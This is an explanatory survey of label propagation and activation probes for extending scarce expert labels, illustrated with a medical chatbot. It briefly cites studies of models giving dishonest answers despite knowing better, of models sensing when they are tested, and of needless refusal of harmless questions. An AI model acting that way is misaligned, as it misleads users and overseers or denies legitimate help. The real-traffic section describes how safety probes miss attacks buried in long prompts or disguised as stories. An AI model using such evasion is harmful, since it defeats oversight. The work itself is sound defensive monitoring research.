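# Extending a few expert judgments to many cases through a model's learned features

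## What does it mean to propagate an expert's judgment?

To propagate an expert's judgment is to label cases that nobody has judged, based on how similar a model represents them as being to cases an expert has judged. Machine-learning researchers have worked on the idea since the early 2000s, under the names label propagation and semi-supervised learning (learning from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones). Suppose a hospital wants to know which of 50,000 answers from a medical chatbot contain dangerous advice. A specialist has time to judge only 500, so the other 49,500 must be labelled some other way or left unlabelled.

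Expert labels have long been scarce. *Semi-Supervised Learning with Graphs* (Zhu, 2005) attributes this to the effort labelling requires from experienced annotators, whereas unlabelled data is fairly easy to collect. *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions* (Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty, 2003) gives an extreme example, in which expert crystallographers can take months to produce a single label for a protein's shape. More recently, *Learning from Limited Labels* (2026) describes the same difficulty with recordings of Indian music, where a small labelled set has to be used for a whole corpus.

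### From seed set to use

The specialist's 500 judgments are expert labels, and together they form the seed set. A model then turns every answer, judged or not, into numbers. Activations are the many intermediate numbers a neural network computes while processing a text. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the whole text, and a good embedding places similar texts close together. A feature is a property of the text that the model represents internally, such as the presence of a drug dose.

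A rule then spreads the labels to the unjudged cases. It may copy the label of the nearest judged case, average over several neighbours, or fit a probe, which is a small classifier trained on the activations. Each unjudged case gets a propagated label, usually based on a numerical score, and no expert has checked either. *Bounding Box Label Propagation for Re-Annotation of Document Layout Analysis Datasets* (2026) follows this pipeline for the objects on document pages. It links each object to the 20 others with the most similar embeddings and passes labels along the links until the labels stop changing.

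A few measures describe how well this works. Say that 1,000 of the 50,000 answers are truly dangerous, and that propagation marks 1,500 as dangerous, 800 of them correctly. Recall, the share of truly dangerous answers found, is 80%. Precision, the share of marked answers that are truly dangerous, is 53%. Overall accuracy is 98.2%, only slightly better than the 98% from calling every answer harmless. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous answer scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering. It doesn't depend on the cutoff for marking answers as dangerous, so a high AUROC is compatible with poor recall or poor precision.

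### Averaging over neighbours

The oldest version is graph label propagation, which goes back to a technical report by Zhu and Ghahramani (2002), *Learning from labeled and unlabeled data with label propagation*. Each case is a point in a network, and links join similar cases, with more weight on a link the more similar the two cases are. Judged cases keep their expert labels, 1 or 0. Every other case takes the weighted average of its neighbours' scores, and the averaging repeats until the scores stop changing. Zhu and colleagues showed that a connected network has only one set of final scores, which minimises the sum, over all links, of the link's weight times the squared difference between the scores at its two ends. The obvious cutoff for turning these scores back into labels of 1 or 0 is one half.

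Suppose four answers form a chain, A–B–C–D, and the specialist has labelled A dangerous (1) and D harmless (0). If all three links have weight 1, then B = (1 + C)/2 and C = (B + 0)/2, which gives B = 2/3 and C = 1/3. After the cutoff, B counts as dangerous and C as harmless.

If the link between C and D instead has weight 0.1, because the embedding places D some way off, C becomes B/1.1 and the solution moves to B ≈ 0.92 and C ≈ 0.83. An electrical analogy that Zhu and colleagues use confirms this. Each link is a resistor whose resistance is one divided by its weight, A is held at one volt, and D is grounded. The resistances are 1, 1 and 10, so ten twelfths of the voltage drop falls across the weak link and C is at 10/12 of a volt. Each point's value is also the probability that a random walker starting there reaches A before D, if the walker chooses each step in proportion to the link weights.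 For C, that probability is 0.83.

Both B and C now count as dangerous, though only the representation changed. The method therefore depends on the smoothness assumption, which is that labels change where the representation has gaps and stay the same where cases lie close together. In *Probabilistic Label Spreading*, Klees, Riedlinger and colleagues (2026) assume that cases close to one another have similar labels in regions where data are dense.

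Suppose the specialist would label B and C differently. Both answers recommend the same drug in nearly the same words, but C gives a safe dose, and the embedding barely registers the dose. The label propagated to C is then wrong, despite its score of 0.83. More unlabelled answers would not correct it as long as the gap stayed between C and D. An expert label on C would correct it, and so would a representation in which the dose mattered.

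The chain is also an easier case for the method than real data. In *Semi-Supervised Learning with the Graph Laplacian*, Nadler, Srebro and Zhou (2009) worked out what happens when the labelled cases stay few and the number of unlabelled ones grows without limit. On a line, the score between two labelled points changes at a rate inversely proportional to the square of the data's density. Where the data are a tenth as dense, the score changes a hundred times as fast, much as it does across the weak link. In two or more dimensions, however, the scores become nearly constant everywhere except for sharp spikes at the labelled points, because a random walker takes so long to reach one of the few labels that its starting point hardly affects which one it reaches first.

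In their simulation of 3,000 points in two clusters, with four points labelled, the natural cutoff misclassified 45% of the points, close to guessing. A better-placed cutoff gave sensible labels from the same scores. Calder, Cook and colleagues (2020), in *Poisson Learning*, found the same on images of handwritten digits. Label propagation was about 95% accurate with 16 labels per digit but about 16% accurate with one. Subtracting the constant towards which each digit's score had drifted raised the one-label accuracy to 85.9% with no new labels, so the differences between scores still held useful information. With a very small seed set, the size of a propagated score is therefore a poor guide to confidence, even where the ordering is good.

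### When does nearness carry a label?

Later work mostly uses embeddings from a model that someone else has already trained. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2020), in *Train and You'll Miss It*, used such embeddings to extend hand-written labelling rules to more cases. One rule marks a YouTube comment as spam if it contains the words "check out". Each rule gives a label, called a vote, to the cases it covers and abstains on the rest. Their method, Epoxy, gives an uncovered case the vote of the nearest covered case if the covered case lies within a chosen radius r. Beyond that radius the rule still abstains, whereas graph propagation scores every case that a path connects to a labelled case.

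Their guarantee needs a measurable form of smoothness. Let M(r) be an upper limit on the probability that two randomly drawn cases have different true labels, given that they lie within distance r of each other. Let a be the rule's original accuracy, above one half, and p the share of cases it covers. With a suitable way of weighting the neighbours' votes, the accuracy after extension is at least

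a − (2a − 1) · M(r) / [p² (1 + Lq)].

Here q is the probability that two random cases lie within r of each other, and L is a lower limit on how often exactly one case in such a pair is covered. The bracket (1 + Lq) lies between 1 and 2, so the result depends mostly on M(r) and p. A wider radius covers more cases but usually raises M(r), so coverage trades off against accuracy.

The p² in the denominator greatly weakens the bound for small seed sets. The bound can stay above a coin toss only if M(r) is smaller than p². For a rule that covers 16% of cases, that means fewer than about 2.6% of close pairs may disagree. If one treats the specialist's 500 judgments as a rule that covers 1% of the 50,000 answers, fewer than one close pair in 10,000 may disagree. Few real problems have so little disagreement. The true accuracy can be far higher than the lower bound, but the theorem guarantees little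 when the seed set is small.

A successor method, Liger, has a simpler guarantee that does not divide by coverage. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Shoring Up the Foundations*, measure accuracy on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the newly covered cases, accuracy falls by at most (1 + β) M(r), where β is the rule's accuracy near places where the label changes and is never more than 1. A rule that is right 95% of the time scores 0.9 on this scale. If M(r) is 0.1, the rule scores at least 0.7 on the newly covered cases, which means it is right at least 85% of the time. The tradeoff is a stricter M(r), defined as the chance that a covered case has any uncovered case within r that carries a different label.

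Klees and colleagues prove that, as a collection grows, their estimates of the label probabilities converge on the true ones even while the number of annotations per case falls towards zero. The proof assumes that the label probabilities vary smoothly across the embedding space. For n cases in a d-dimensional space, the total number of annotations required grows as n^(1 − 1/(2(d + 1))) · log n. In 20 dimensions the exponent is about 0.98, so the total grows almost as fast as the collection.

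In experiments on six text and video tasks, Epoxy scored 4.1 points higher on average than the same rules without extension. On the spam task, the rules' average coverage rose from 16% to 23%, and accuracy rose from 83.6% to 89.6%. Widening the radius improved results on each task up to a point and then made them worse, as expected from the trade-off.

The choice of embedding mattered much more on one of the video tasks, finding basketball clips. Without extension, the rules had an F1 score (a single figure that combines precision and recall) of 27.9. Extending them with embeddings from an older image network raised the score to 31.3, and using a newer network raised it to 42.5. With embeddings from CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, Liger reached 69.6.

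*Follow the Geometry, Not the Model* (David and Weinshall, 2026) gives the clearest current evidence that most of the accuracy comes from the embedding, which is in place before any labels are supplied. The study ran one propagation rule with 400 labels on a set of photographs in 100 classes and changed only the embedding. Accuracy was 7% with the weakest embedding, 50% with one trained on the photographs themselves, and 80% with DINOv2, which had learned from 142 million other images. With DINOv2, copying the nearest label gave 73%, and the best propagation rule gave 83%. These results are encouraging for everyday objects, but photographs of such objects can't show whether a general-purpose embedding separates cases the way a specialist would.

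In one of Liger's experiments, the embedding could not separate cases that had different labels. The task was to decide whether two people named in a news sentence are married. A sentence that names several people appears in the data once for each pair, with different labels but identical text, and so identical embeddings. No rule based on distance can tell these cases apart. This is the same problem as with B and C, except that the distance is now zero. The researchers added the expert's question to the representation by appending a question that named the two people, and F1 rose from 48.5 to 52.2.

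### Training, flagging and counting

The use of propagated labels determines how good they must be and which mistakes matter. The hospital could train a model on them, use them to pick answers for the specialist to read, or use them to estimate what share of answers is dangerous.

Labelling errors do the most harm in training when the mislabelled cases share a feature. A model with enough data can partly average out random mistakes, but if every safe-dose answer that resembles C is labelled "dangerous", the new model learns that mistake as if it were the specialist's judgment. Propagation tends to produce such shared errors because neighbours inherit them together. How the labels are spread also matters. With one expert label per class, David and Weinshall's classifier reached 29.4% accuracy on the expert labels alone. Adding labels that the classifier itself was confident about, with an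 adaptive cutoff, lowered accuracy to 27.2%, while adding labels propagated through the embedding instead raised it to 39.2%.

For flagging, a miss is worse than a false alarm. A false alarm takes a few minutes of the specialist's time, and reading the answer corrects it. A dangerous answer with a low score goes into the excluded pool, the cases set aside as negative, where normally no expert will see it. Recall therefore matters most, while precision affects how much time the specialist spends reading. A badly placed cutoff does limited harm, since the specialist can read further down the list. A kind of danger that lies far from every case in the seed set is a greater threat, because its members may all score low. *SYNAPSE-G* (2025) applies propagation to rare events of this sort. It starts from synthetic examples, because real positives are hard to find, and one of its two variants sends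 their neighbours in a large unlabelled collection for labelling.

An estimated rate can be correct even when many individual labels are wrong, as long as the errors cancel. A procedure that misses 500 of the 1,000 dangerous answers and wrongly marks 500 harmless ones gives the correct rate of 2%, but it is a poor way to find the dangerous answers. The earlier procedure, with 80% recall, finds more of them but overestimates the rate at 3%. Graph propagation is prone to errors that do not cancel. Zhu and colleagues warned that the plain cutoff often gives "severely unbalanced classification" because the network "does not reflect the classification goal". They rescale the scores until the classes have the desired proportions.

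That may be a sensible fix for training or flagging. For estimating a rate, it is circular if the proportions are guessed, because the proportion is what we are trying to estimate. The proportions could come from the seed set, but only if its cases were a random sample. In that case, 500 expert labels are already enough to estimate a 2% rate to within about 1.2 percentage points, without any propagation. Propagated labels can still narrow that margin if an expert also labels a random audit sample, which is then used to correct them.

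## How many labels does a feature direction need?

Propagation between neighbours depends on overall similarity, so it fails when two answers differ only in a detail that barely changes the embedding, such as the dose of a drug. A feature direction, which is a direction in activation space along which one property grows stronger, can handle such cases better. A case's position along the direction is its score. If the dose changes the activations even slightly, a probe can give that change a large weight and everything else almost none. Finding out which changes should get a large weight requires the expert's labels.

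A probe needs to be tested on labelled cases outside its training set, because a perfect fit to a small seed set is no evidence that it works. For example, Llama-3.3-70B, the open Meta language model used in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025), represents each token (a word or part of a word) by 8,192 numbers at each layer. A simple probe has one weight for each of those numbers. With so many weights and only ten cases, some flat boundary will almost always separate the positives from the negatives, even if the expert assigned the labels at random.

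### Four ways to find a direction

Write x for the activations of one case at one layer, taken from the last token or averaged over all tokens. The simplest probe is the difference of means. It subtracts the average activations of the negatives, μ₋, from those of the positives, μ₊:

θ = μ₊ − μ₋

The score of a new case is θ · x, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. A natural cutoff is the score of the point midway between μ₊ and μ₋. Every labelled case in a class counts equally.

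A logistic probe turns the score into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · x + b)))

Training searches for the weights w and the offset b that minimise the sum of −log p over the positives and −log(1 − p) over the negatives, usually with a penalty on large weights. A confident mistake adds a lot to this sum and a confident correct answer adds almost nothing, so the cases near the boundary have the most influence.

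An attention probe gives every token its own score and its own share of the total. For tokens with activations x₁ to xₙ, the score of the text is

Σⱼ aⱼ (v · xⱼ), where aⱼ = exp(q · xⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(q · xᵢ).

The vector v scores the tokens, and q sets their shares aⱼ, which add up to 1. Training fits both v and q. In one request that McKenzie and colleagues examined, "jammer" scored high under v, but "research" and "purposes" got the largest shares, so the request as a whole came out as low-stakes.

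The last type uses a sparse autoencoder, a network trained without labels to rewrite activations as a very long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can often put a name to a feature, such as "mentions of living rooms". Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, computed for each feature i

|average of zᵢ over the positives − average of zᵢ over the negatives|,

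where zᵢ is the feature's activity. They kept the k features with the largest values, with k usually 16 or 128, and fitted a logistic probe to those alone. The hope is that labels go further when they have to settle a hundred weights instead of thousands.

### When the direction picks up something else

Suppose the activations have only two coordinates. The specialist has labelled two answers dangerous, at (2, 1) and (4, 1), and two harmless, at (0, 1) and (0, 3). The averages are (3, 1) and (0, 2), so the difference of means is (3, −1). The midpoint of the averages is (1.5, 1.5), and its score, 3 × 1.5 − 1.5 = 3, is the cutoff.

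A new answer at (2, 2) scores 6 − 2 = 4, so the probe flags it. The probe also flags an answer at (1, −1), which scores 3 + 1 = 4. This answer's first coordinate is low, and with the seed set's average second coordinate, 1.5, it would have scored only 1.5 and passed. If the second coordinate encodes text length, the probe has flagged this answer for being short. The dangerous answers in the seed set were shorter on average, so the difference of means also reflects length. Length is a confound, a property that correlates with the label in the seed set but isn't what the expert was judging.

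Labelling more short dangerous answers and long harmless ones would not help, because the direction would still depend on length. Labelling the single answer (1, −1) as harmless removes that dependence. The harmless average moves to (1/3, 1) and the direction becomes (8/3, 0). The probe still flags (2, 2) but no longer flags (1, −1).

A logistic probe with a weak penalty, trained on the original four cases, would rely on length less but would still flag (1, −1). Its boundary lies near the middle of the widest gap between the classes, which runs between (2, 1) and (0, 1), two answers of equal length. A boundary that ignored length would pass exactly through (1, −1), but the harmless answer at (0, 3) tilts the probe's boundary slightly, which puts (1, −1) on the dangerous side. If both harmless answers had been at (0, 3), the boundary would have tilted much more.

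Kantamneni and colleagues found a confound of this kind in a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts. One sparse autoencoder feature separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82 but responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human texts in a space. Testing on held-out texts did not expose the problem because they came from the same dataset and had the same difference in endings.

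Single words can have the same effect. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to recognise high-stakes conversations, where a bad answer could do serious harm. Their probe flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit, but stopped flagging it when they deleted "emergency", even though they had removed training examples that a simple word-counting classifier could classify too easily.

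A simple check is to measure how well the suspected confound predicts the label by itself. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) did this for a difference-of-means probe that distinguishes test prompts from prompts in real use. The probe had an AUROC of 0.816, against 0.584 for a classifier that used only prompt length. Length alone can't explain the probe's performance, though it may still contribute to it. A stronger safeguard is to remove the confound from the data. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) tested probes for harmful replies mostly on pairs of replies to the same user request, one harmful and one harmless. A probe that tracked only the topic would score at chance on these pairs.

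### Ten positives and many negatives

If the specialist draws 500 answers at random and 2% are dangerous, the seed set will contain about ten positives and 490 negatives. Researchers often balance the classes before training, which here would discard about 480 of the negatives.

In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) found that it is better to keep surplus negative examples than to discard them to match the number of positives. They trained probes to detect spam emails and dishonest answers, using either as many negatives as positives or all the negatives they had (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty). With 1 to 10 positives, the extra negatives raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains shrank to zero on spam and 0.007 on honesty.

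The difference of means suggests why. Suppose that a coordinate has variance s² within each class. The random error in that coordinate of θ then has variance

s²/n₊ + s²/n₋,

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of labelled positives and negatives. With ten of each, this is s²/5. With ten positives and unlimited negatives it falls to s²/10, which is also what twenty of each would give. Extra negatives are thus worth at most a doubling of the positives, and beyond that point only more positives reduce the error. Other probes need not follow this formula exactly, but the same limit probably applies roughly.

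The negatives may not even need labels. In a random sample of unjudged answers, 2% are dangerous, so the average of the sample is close to 0.98μ₋ + 0.02μ₊. Subtracting that from μ₊ leaves 0.98(μ₊ − μ₋), which is the same direction, slightly shortened. For this probe the specialist could therefore spend nearly all the available time on finding positives, provided that the ones found are typical of the rest. (How to find them is a question about choosing the seed set.)

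A language model can also write extra positives. Tyagi and Heimersheim gave GPT-4o-mini the few real spam emails and asked for new ones. For the five best probes, doubling the set this way worked best, raising AUROC by 0.026, about as much as doubling the number of real positives. Across all 13 probes, tripling worked best. Expanding the set ten or twenty times made performance worse on average, especially when there were very few real emails to start from. Some of the generated emails were near-copies of one another, and many near-copies can shift the average of the positives away from where it should be.

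These gains carried over only partly to a different source of spam, text messages. There, the extra negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 with 1 to 10 positives but lowered it by 0.011 with 50 to 150. Recall at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by about 3 percentage points in the first range and about 6 in the second.

Hospitals have a further reason for caution, because the researchers kept only cases in which the probed model could give the right answer when asked, such as emails it correctly identified as spam. That makes sense for studying dishonesty, where a model gives a false answer despite having the right one. But a medical chatbot may recommend a dangerous dose because it hasn't learned that the dose is dangerous, and then there may be no direction to find with ten labels.

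### How many kinds of case are there?

Unlike spam emails, which have a lot in common, dangerous medical answers may vary widely. An answer that recommends an overdose, one that misses a drug interaction and one that gives false reassurance about chest pain share little except that a specialist judged them dangerous. Checkervarty measured how much difficulty this sort of variety adds, using three concepts and 14 evaluation sets with 6,462 conversations in all.

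One concept was whether a situation is high-stakes, with evaluation sets ranging from surgical notes to software agents that call tools. Another was whether a reply could harm a person. For the third, whether a reply follows the user's instruction, each of six sets covered a different way of failing, such as refusing a harmless question, contradicting a document that the user supplied, or answering an earlier question again. Four language models wrote the training conversations. Checkervarty trained probes on 10 to 590 of them and fitted a curve to the results:

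A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k))

Here A(n) is the AUROC with n training examples, L is the starting AUROC, U is the AUROC the curve approaches, and k is the curve's steepness. The half-gain size m is the number of examples needed for half of the improvement from L to U. If k is 1, 90% of the improvement takes nine times as many examples.

The median half-gain size was 22 examples for high-stakes situations, 22 for harmful replies and 164 for instruction following. The choice of concept and evaluation set explained 42–45% of the variation in half-gain size (on a logarithmic scale). The model that wrote the data, the amount of detail in its prompt and the model being probed together explained less than 10%.

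Instruction following might simply be harder to detect. To test this, Checkervarty split the training data by kind of case, with one kind for each evaluation set, and compared probes trained on a single kind with probes trained on the whole mixture. The experiment used both generated conversations and existing ones from the same sources as the evaluation sets. The table lists the figure for generated conversations first and existing ones second.

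| Concept | Kinds | Half-gain size, own kind only | Half-gain size, all kinds mixed | AUROC on the other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 4 | 7 / 12 | 8 / 16 | 0.98 / 0.87 |
| Harmful reply | 4 | 7 / 9 | 18 / 20 | 0.86 / 0.75 |
| Instruction following | 6 | 11 / 17 | 117 / 75 | 0.80 / 0.59 |

Within a single kind, all three concepts needed few examples, with a half-gain size of only 7 to 11 generated examples or 9 to 17 existing ones. The concepts differed in how well a probe trained on one kind worked on the others. A probe trained on surgical notes also worked well on tool-calling agents, but one trained on existing examples of needless refusal was close to chance on every other way of failing to follow an instruction. In a mixture of six such kinds, most of the examples do little for any one of them. Checkervarty attributes 79% of the gap between instruction following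 and the other two concepts on generated data, and 66% on existing data, to this lack of transfer.

This leads to a rule of thumb for budgeting. Let K be the number of kinds and T the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others. The half-gain size of the mixture is then roughly the half-gain size of one kind multiplied by

1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T).

The multiplier is 1 when one kind fully covers the rest (T = 1) and K when transfer is no better than chance (T = 0.5). The rule came within a factor of two of the measured multiplier for 12 of the 14 evaluation sets of existing conversations and 8 of the 13 sets of generated ones.

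Suppose the specialist lists five kinds of dangerous answer and a pilot gives T = 0.6, so the multiplier is 4.2. If one kind needs about 12 examples, the mixture needs about 50, half of them dangerous because the training sets in the study were balanced. If 2% of answers are dangerous, the specialist would have to read about 1,250 random ones to find 25, and those labels would achieve only half of the possible improvement. Keeping all the negatives would help somewhat. Still, 500 random labels seem too few for a concept like this, though reasonable for one whose kinds resemble each other.

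The curves for existing conversations show how many examples the rest of the improvement can require. With 80 examples, average AUROC was 0.93 for harmful replies, 0.90 for high-stakes situations and 0.79 for instruction following. Instruction following reached 0.97 with 300 examples.

It is less clear how these numbers translate into expert labels. Most of the training data was synthetic, and language models supplied most of the labels. GPT-4o rated the high-stakes conversations. For the other two concepts, a pair was kept only if two model judgments supported its labels, and people checked 30–40% of those samples by hand. Borderline cases tend to drop out this way, which leaves cleaner data than a specialist would see. Training also used a separate labelled set of 290 to 1,908 conversations, depending on the concept, to decide when to stop, and a hospital would have to budget for such labels.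 (For the curves on existing conversations, training used a synthetic set to decide when to stop.) The individual estimates are also rough, and the contrast between concepts is more reliable than any single number. For a third of the curves that rose at all, the 95% interval for the half-gain size spans more than a factor of ten.

In one comparison, probes trained on real conversations of the right kind approached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00, while those trained on generated conversations typically levelled off at 0.84 to 0.96. Adding more generated examples of the same kind did not close the gap.

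### Do sparse autoencoder features save labels?

Kantamneni and colleagues found that adding sparse autoencoder probes to a set of ordinary probes brought no average improvement across 113 classification datasets. This held at every training-set size they tested, from 2 to 1,024 examples. For each dataset, they used validation data to pick the best ordinary probe, then picked again with the sparse autoencoder probes included. The added probes also didn't help when one class was rare. Sparse autoencoders might be expected to help most when labels are scarce, because they learn their features from unlabelled text and the expert would only have to show which features matter.

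The features were also narrower than their names suggested. One that responded to "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 at finding the phrase in English text but 0.64 in French translation, because it did not activate on the French phrase.

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, were more positive. Their data include 2,610 passages that experts labelled by hand for harassment, violence and other restricted content, which makes this part unusually relevant. On most of their tasks, probes on sparse autoencoder features beat probes on the raw activations of GPT-4o. But the sparse autoencoder probes used each feature's highest value anywhere in the passage, while the raw probes used only the last token.

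That difference probably accounts for much of the advantage. When Kantamneni and colleagues took the highest value over the passage in the same way, sparse autoencoder probes won on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. When the competing method also used the whole passage, through an attention probe, the figure fell to 8.7%.

Tillman and Mossing appended a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" to each passage and trained the probe on the activations at the end of the question. This was broadly the most label-efficient method they tried, but it required running the model once more on every passage. The method resembles the fix for the marriage task, where adding the expert's question to the text made the representation more useful. On passages in a different language or format from the training data, the probe with the question did as well as the plain last-token probe or better.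 The sparse autoencoder probe did worse than the plain probe in two of four such tests.

They also asked the model the question directly and used its answer, which takes no labels. This was hard to beat with few labels, and probes overtook it only as the training set grew. Putting up to 32 labelled examples into the prompt did not improve the model's answers, and tended to make them worse for harassment and violence. An expert with a few dozen labels should therefore compare any probe with the model's direct answers before relying on the probe.

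Sparse autoencoders may still have narrower uses. In Tyagi and Heimersheim's spam experiments, probes built on them kept improving with ten or twenty times as many positive examples, most of them synthetic, while the gains of linear probes tapered off and probes that compare a case with the average of each class got much worse. Named features can also help an expert spot a confound such as the full stops. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found that an ordinary logistic probe pointed to the same confound, because the tokens it scored highest in a large body of text were also punctuation.

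### What happens on real traffic?

A learning curve shows how much labels improve performance on cases like those in the evaluation set, but users may send different kinds of cases. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They had 3,175 training examples, which is a lot for this field, including 1,928 short attack prompts that security experts had curated and labelled.

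On other short attacks, a linear probe averaged over all tokens missed 14% and an attention probe missed 10%. When the researchers placed attacks inside very long prompts full of code, the probes missed 99% and 88%, respectively. A 100-token request is one nine-thousandth of a 900,000-token prompt, so it hardly affects the linear probe's average.

More labels on short prompts would not have solved this. Using only the highest-scoring tokens of the same attention probe caught every long attack, but it also flagged 44% of long harmless prompts, since a long text offers many chances for a stray high score. Another probe, trained on the same kind of short examples, took a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and used the highest average. It missed 3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts. Adding long examples to the training of an attention probe gave similar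 results at 22 times the training cost.

The window probe still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation and 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories to disguise them. Google has since put probes informed by this work into use in Gemini.

By contrast, McKenzie and colleagues trained their high-stakes probes only on synthetic conversations. They tested the probes on six outside datasets, including medical notes and chatbot logs. The average AUROC was above 0.91, but with the cutoff set to allow 1% false alarms, the best probe found only 43% of the high-stakes cases.

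At those rates, a probe would flag 430 of the 1,000 dangerous answers among the hospital's 50,000, along with 490 harmless ones. The specialist would read these 920 answers, and the other 570 dangerous ones would stay in the excluded pool. A looser cutoff would find more of them, but at a false-alarm rate of 20% the specialist would have to read 9,800 harmless answers. Real traffic could also be harder to classify than the test data, because the researchers discarded cases that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so the probes may partly have learned its particular idea of high stakes, although people who checked samples mostly agreed with its labels.

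Further training on just 32 labeled examples from the dataset where the probe would be used, half of them high-stakes, improved its performance. With more examples, the probe outperformed the best of the language models that the researchers had prompted to do the same job. Training first on the synthetic conversations still helped even with 256 such examples. For the specialist, this suggests using synthetic data to teach the probe the general idea of a dangerous answer, and using the expert labels for the chatbot's own answers.

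## Can one judgment settle a whole cluster of explanations?

Every expert label so far has been a judgment on one case. An expert can also judge the reason behind a model's output. If a probe flags 200 of the hospital's answers for the same reason, the specialist might judge that reason once and apply the verdict to all 200. The work saved depends on how alike the 200 answers are and on whether the reason shown to the specialist produced the flags.

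However, an expert's judgment of a reason doesn't settle how each answer should be labeled. Suppose the probe flagged the 200 answers because they contain the word "emergency", and the specialist decides that the word is no sign of danger. The flags then have no support, but some of the answers may still be dangerous, so reversing all 200 labels would be a mistake. It is safer to remove the bad reason from the model and score the answers again.

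### Grouping explanations

Spectral relevance analysis groups a classifier's explanations so that a person can inspect a few groups instead of thousands of cases. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) developed it for images. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to people's body language.

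The method starts with a relevance map for each image, which gives every pixel a score for its contribution to the output. The scores come from working backwards through the network. If neuron i contributes z_ij to the input of neuron j, it receives a matching share of j's relevance:

R_i = Σⱼ (z_ij / Σₖ z_kj) · R_j

The total score stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the output. The method then shrinks each map to a 20 × 20 grid by summing the scores within each block, and links each map to the maps most similar to it. This gives the same kind of network as in graph label propagation, except that the points are explanations and none has a label.

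Spectral clustering looks for groups with many links inside them and few links between them. Let W be the matrix of link weights and D the diagonal matrix of each point's total link weight. The number of zero eigenvalues of L = D − W equals the number of completely separate groups. Weakly linked groups produce eigenvalues near zero, followed by a jump called the eigengap. The number of eigenvalues before the jump suggests how many groups there are.

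Take four explanations in a chain, A–B–C–D, with weight 1 on the outer links and 0.1 on the middle one. The eigenvalues are 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.1, so the gap suggests two groups. The eigenvector for 0.095 is roughly (1, 0.9, −0.9, −1), and its signs put A and B in one group and C and D in the other. If the middle link also has weight 1, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.59, 2 and 3.41, and no single gap stands out. (The published method rescales L so that collections of different sizes are comparable.)

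Finally, a person looks at the maps and images in each group and decides whether what they share is a legitimate reason for the output.

### The horse classifier and the copyright tag

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied the method to PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. They compared a neural network with an older type of classifier based on local image statistics. The two were almost equally good at finding horses. Average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks horse photos above others, was 81.6% for the neural network and 80.5% for the older classifier.

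The older classifier's relevance maps of the horse photos fell into four groups. One group highlighted horses and riders, and another highlighted hurdles and other riding scenery. The other two, one of portrait and one of landscape photos, highlighted a copyright tag near the bottom of the picture. About a fifth of the horse photos carried such a tag because they came from the same horse-themed website. Neither the photos themselves nor the neural network's maps formed such groups.

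The researchers then removed the tag from a horse photo, and the older classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled the car a horse.

Checking labels one at a time would not have exposed this problem, since the tagged photos show horses and the classifier labelled them correctly. Researchers had used the benchmark for years without noticing the tag. Grouping also revealed a shortcut in the neural network that Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed when they inspected maps from all 20 classes by eye. The network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added to make the photos square, and in aeroplane photos this padding was usually plain blue sky. These examples show that the method can find shortcuts, but they don't show what share of them it finds.

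### Turning the verdict into a repair

With hundreds of classes, nobody can examine the eigenvalues of each one. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) therefore ranked classes by a separability score, which compares the distance between a class's clusters with the spread inside them. A person starts with the highest-scoring classes, where some images have unusually distinct explanations.

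They also used the resulting groups to repair the model. Images in the "copyright tag" group serve as positives and other images of the same class as negatives, and a probe trained on them gives a direction v for the tag. All of the probe's training labels come from a verdict on one group. If v has length 1 and z is the average activation of the untagged images, the repair replaces each image's activations x with

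x − (v · x)v + (v · z)v.

Every image then has the same position along v, so the later layers get no information about whether the tag is there. This repair requires no retraining, but it assumes that everything else the model uses lies at right angles to v. Alternatively, one can add the tag to images of other classes and continue training, so that the tag no longer predicts the class.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested such repairs under harsh conditions, using nine versions of five image datasets. Eight of the versions had 1,000 images for training and validation, and at least one class in which 98% of the images followed the shortcut. The remaining images in such a class formed a rare group of ten, with eight for training and two for validation. Both classes had a rare group in the "symmetric"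 versions, and only one did in the "asymmetric" versions.

Spectral relevance analysis gave usable labels for only five of the nine versions. It worked almost perfectly on synthetic squares, where the shortcut was background brightness. It failed when the task was to recognise blond hair and the shortcut was the person's gender. In that case, the groups often reflected background colour, which may have been a second, accidental shortcut. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable groups, so the researchers had to draw them by hand on two-dimensional plots after trying many settings. They knew which shortcut they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could have found the same groups.

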